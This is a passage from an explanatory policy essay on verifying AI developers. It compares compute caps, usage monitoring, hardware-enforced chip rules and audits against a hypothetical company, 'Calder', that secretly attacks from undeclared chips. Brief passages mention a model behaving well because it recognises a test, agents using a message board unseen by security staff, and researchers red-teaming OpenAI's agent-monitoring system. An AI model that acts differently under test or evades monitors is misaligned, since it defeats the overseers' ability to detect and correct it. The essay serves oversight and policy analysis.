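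If premise 2 is true after all, this design gives false reassurance, because a clean report on what Calder did last week is little evidence of what it might do tonight. If premise 4 is false and outsiders can trust Calder, the costly neutral data centre that governments built was unnecessary, because they could have asked Calder for the same information.

### When a report comes too late

A warning is useful only if detection and response together take less time than conversion. Suppose the deceptive Calder needs six hours to turn off the model's misuse protections, connect attack tools and load a list of targets.

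| How the check works | Time to notice | Time to respond | Within six hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors review records weekly, then governments negotiate | Up to 7 days | 30 days | No |
| Software reviews records continuously, then governments negotiate | 10 minutes | 30 days | No |
| Software reviews records continuously, then an inspector on site stops the job | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Yes |

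Faster detection alone does not help. The third arrangement works because governments have agreed in advance that somebody at the data centre may act without consulting them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about training. A system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning", so Daley wants monitoring during the run and a quick way to challenge it.

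Letting an inspector or a machine stop work also risks interrupting legitimate jobs. If Calder ran 100,000 jobs a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would interrupt ten legitimate jobs daily. Some of these might be urgent, such as a hospital's search for the flaw that an intruder is using. Governments could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

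Even a late report may deter a company that fears punishment, unless the company's own government ordered the attack. The threat of losing reactor fuel restrained some governments in a similar way.

### Building the rules into the chips

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how a chip could enforce a rule by itself. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. It could record what the chip did, so the owner could prove it later, or block jobs that broke the rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable itself. Even if Calder's leaders changed their minds about attacking a rival, the chips would still block the job, so a working version would be a kind of foreclosure guarantee.

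Rival governments would first have to trust the same device. They could adapt commercial security designs, but companies usually build these in a hurry and for lower stakes. They could design a new device together and make each side justify every choice, so that neither could easily hide a weakness. If they could not cooperate on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Duplication would add to the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price would be tolerable.

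The factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, inspectors from each bloc and detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

With a single compromised device, the chance is only 0.1 per cent. This difference matters because secretly training a large model would take a great many devices, whereas one might be enough to copy a finished model out of the protected system.

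This design suits someone who believes both premise 2 and premise 4, because it lengthens the conversion time so that nobody has to respond within hours. The deceptive Calder would have to defeat the enclosure or find ordinary chips. If that took two months and inspectors noticed within a week, governments would have more than seven weeks to act.

Premise 1 is again the weak point, because a copy of the weights would also run on unprotected chips. Governments would need a register of older chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would remain outside the system. They argue that the most powerful models, which they consider the main danger, would still be under control. Their argument is plausible for training such models, but an attack with an existing model might need only the 64 chips in Calder's warehouse. The protected devices would therefore also have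 to keep the weights from leaving the data centre.

It may also be impossible to determine from the chip whether a job is permitted, because the same commands can test a client's network with its consent or attack a rival's without it. Someone would have to maintain a list of authorised targets, and a falsified list would let attacks through even if the hardware worked correctly.

If the pessimistic premises are wrong, governments will have placed a means of control inside the world's most important computers for little benefit. Whoever gained control of the rules could decide what other countries and companies may compute. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several parties to approve each change to the rules, which would make abuse harder but could block urgent corrections.

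### Inspecting the company

Auditors can check things a chip does not record, such as who may use the unprotected model and what happens when an employee objects. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine a developer's models, computing hardware, security and decision-making together. They warn that testing a model on its own can mislead, because a company can also do harm with a system it never releases.

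The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors see and how much they rely on the company's word. Its cost figures are rough guesses.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What could still escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
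| 2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise visits and tests that destroy sample hardware | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

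At level 1, auditors might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they could repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it had followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when they wrote in January 2026, but they guessed that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

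Audits at levels 1 and 2 work only if premise 4 is partly false. They assume that a company's records accurately reflect its conduct and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors. These assumptions are reasonable for a developer that means well but may be careless. For example, an auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 might have asked why one team's discovery that agents were using a message board had not reached the people responsible for security. But if premise 4 is true, a low-level audit can do harm by giving a deceptive company a favourable report to show its critics.

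Employees can reveal what the records leave out. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective means of finding covert projects. He cites the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If the deceptive Calder's plan involved 12 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 54 per cent chance that nobody did. If legal protection and rewards raised each person's chance of reporting to 10 per cent, that figure would fall to 28 per cent. But if AI systems let Calder carry out the plan with three people, each still with a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the figure would rise to 73 per cent.

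Scher's list also includes stationing full-time auditors inside a developer, as the US has done with inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies could also keep records that inspectors can demand, or have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. The signatures would cost very little, but Scher thinks they would be useless against a highly competent cheat.

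### One developer under all four designs

The table assumes that each design works as its supporters intend and that governments use no other.

| Design | If Calder is honest | If Calder is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the capability | It keeps its current model but cannot train a better one, and loses future sales | It cannot train a better model either, but can attack with the one it has |
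| Permit the model and check its use | It carries on working and proves that it followed the rules | An attack from the data centre shows up in the records, perhaps after it has ended. One from the warehouse leaves no record |
| Build rules into the chips | It carries on working, apart from jobs that the chips refuse by mistake | The declared chips refuse the attack, so it must get the weights out and use the warehouse |
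| Inspect the company | It gives auditors time and access, and learns about its own mistakes | It shows the auditors tidy records, but an employee may report the plan |

A developer could use the warehouse to evade the first three designs. Chip tracking could still uncover it if every chip had a record from the factory onwards, but 64 chips are a tiny share of the world's supply. An employee might know about the warehouse, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers whichever other designs governments choose. The hardware would then only need to stop the weights from reaching unmonitored chips.

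Every row of the table places some burden on an honest Calder, but a cap burdens it far more than an audit does. If 19 developers in 20 are honest, most of the burden of any design falls on companies that were never going to attack anyone. On the cautious reading of the argument, a design can still be worthwhile, provided it constrains the dishonest developer. A cap on new training leaves that developer with the model it already has, so it is mainly useful for preventing more dangerous models later.

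### Proving that something is not happening

A developer can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder, as Harack and colleagues explain. For example, the honest Calder could open every room in its data centre and still not show that it had no warehouse.

Arms control inspectors could sometimes rely on physical measurements. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles, one banned and one permitted, that had identical first stages, which inspectors told apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights give no comparable outward sign of what the model will do. A model might also behave well because it has recognised a test, so good behaviour during an inspection is limited evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

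Harack and colleagues describe three ways to make verification easier. Inspectors can start from what a company has declared, since specific claims are easier to check than a general claim of innocence. They can search separately for anything the declaration left out, using satellites, informants or intelligence agencies. They can also check which chips are working in declared data centres, since the supply of chips is finite and each one found there leaves one fewer for hidden data centres. Secret chip production would weaken this last method, although a country that invests heavily in declared factories has less money and fewer engineers for secret ones.

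Searches can reduce doubt without removing it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that Calder has a hidden site, and a search would find such a site 60 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3 per cent.

A second, independent search that also found nothing would reduce it to about 1.7 per cent. More searches would keep lowering it, but each would intrude further on a company that is very probably innocent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

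How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Daley recounts that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

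### Openness against security

The information inspectors need can also help an enemy. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the organisation protecting his regime. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips would help inspectors count them, but it would also help a rival choose targets. One data centre may handle shopping, scientific research and intelligence work at once, so a check on one customer's work could reveal another's.

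Evaluators can also become targets. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In a second incident, outsiders systematically probed its public systems. METR believes that nothing sensitive was obtained in either incident. An evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be a much more attractive target, and developers could safely show it only as much as its security could protect.

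Daley argues that these problems can make one another worse. He imagines an agreement in which the US and China must declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. Each country fears spying, so it restricts what monitors may see. The restrictions leave each unsure whether the other is cheating. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so revive the fear of spying.

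Better technology can speed up this cycle. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images and hiring data. A rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI. Daley therefore concludes that a stronger monitor can make an agreement less likely.

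The confidential checks that Harack and colleagues propose are meant to break the cycle at its first step. If the other government learns only whether Calder complied, it has little to spy on. Harack and colleagues also think the trade-off disappears where intelligence agencies already know whatever an inspection would reveal. Governments can bargain over many details, such as which chips to cover and how long to delay each check, so they have a better chance of finding terms both can accept.

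Daley anticipates part of this answer. Cryptography can limit what a message reveals, but people must still decide how much risk a government should tolerate and who should judge an ambiguous result. It also cannot stop a rival from combining what it learns with information from other sources. Daley recommends measuring how much each method leaks, giving the inspected side proof of how monitors handled its data, and having a trusted panel test possible ways to cheat before politicians argue about them. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing similar work on detecting nuclear tests, which negotiators later used, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

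Daley explains how an agreement could unravel, but he doesn't estimate how strong each step is. If a new check removes more doubt than its opponents can create, the two sides can still converge. The cycle is also likely to be weaker inside one country, where a developer and its auditor share a legal system and don't expect to fight a war against each other. Daley's case is strongest for the agreements that would matter most to the foreign official worried about Astra. He adds that a country that expected AI to give it a lasting, decisive lead would have little reason to join such an agreement.

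### Evaluators inside the companies

Verification so far consists mostly of inspections of companies by people the companies have invited. METR's early work was modest, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* the organisation wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

METR's position has since become much stronger. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR is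 more useful as a reviewer because it can publish such findings instead of only advising in private.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove material in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may publicly object to a removal. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

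Other evaluators get less access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. It also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because the companies feared losing trade secrets. Both companies choose who reviews them, which is a weakness in any audit.

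Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticise it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. This is a fair objection to treating the researchers' silence as proof that all is well, but a weaker one to having them there, since a small team can still find serious problems in the areas it reaches.

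OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI has already allowed a narrower test. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, on 20 October and 5 November.

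These arrangements resemble level 2 of the auditing proposal, with some features of level 3. They assume that outsiders who sit among the staff can learn what a company is doing, which requires premise 4 to be partly false. Such outsiders would probably catch carelessness and might catch a plan that many employees knew about. But the leaders of the deceptive Calder would keep the warehouse out of any system the evaluators could open.

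### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor examines the monitoring and the internal team's checks. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the results and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

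Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also had few deadlines at first, but officials and the companies set some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

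Much of the accord concerns models that hack or enter systems in ways their developers did not expect, so it addresses the incidents of 2026 more than the fear that a company will weaponise a model. It can guard against weaponisation only if premise 4 is false, because the company runs the controls and hires the auditor. The deceptive Calder could sign the accord, comply with every layer at its data centre and still attack from the warehouse. None of the layers, as the two law firms describe them, covers what a company supplies to its own government.

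An Illinois law requires audits from 2028. The law relies less on a company's goodwill than the accord does, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. But the audits' value against a deceptive company would still depend on how much the auditors could see and whether staff could safely talk to them.

None of this offers much to a rival government. The Chinese government cannot send inspectors to Anthropic or OpenAI. It would have to trust American evaluators, selected by the companies, to report on activities that the American government might want to hide. Brundage and colleagues think that checking an agreement between the US and China might require level 4, with several independent teams of auditors and probably government involvement. They write that when the stakes are very high, a party that expects a company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely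 on even a level 3 audit.
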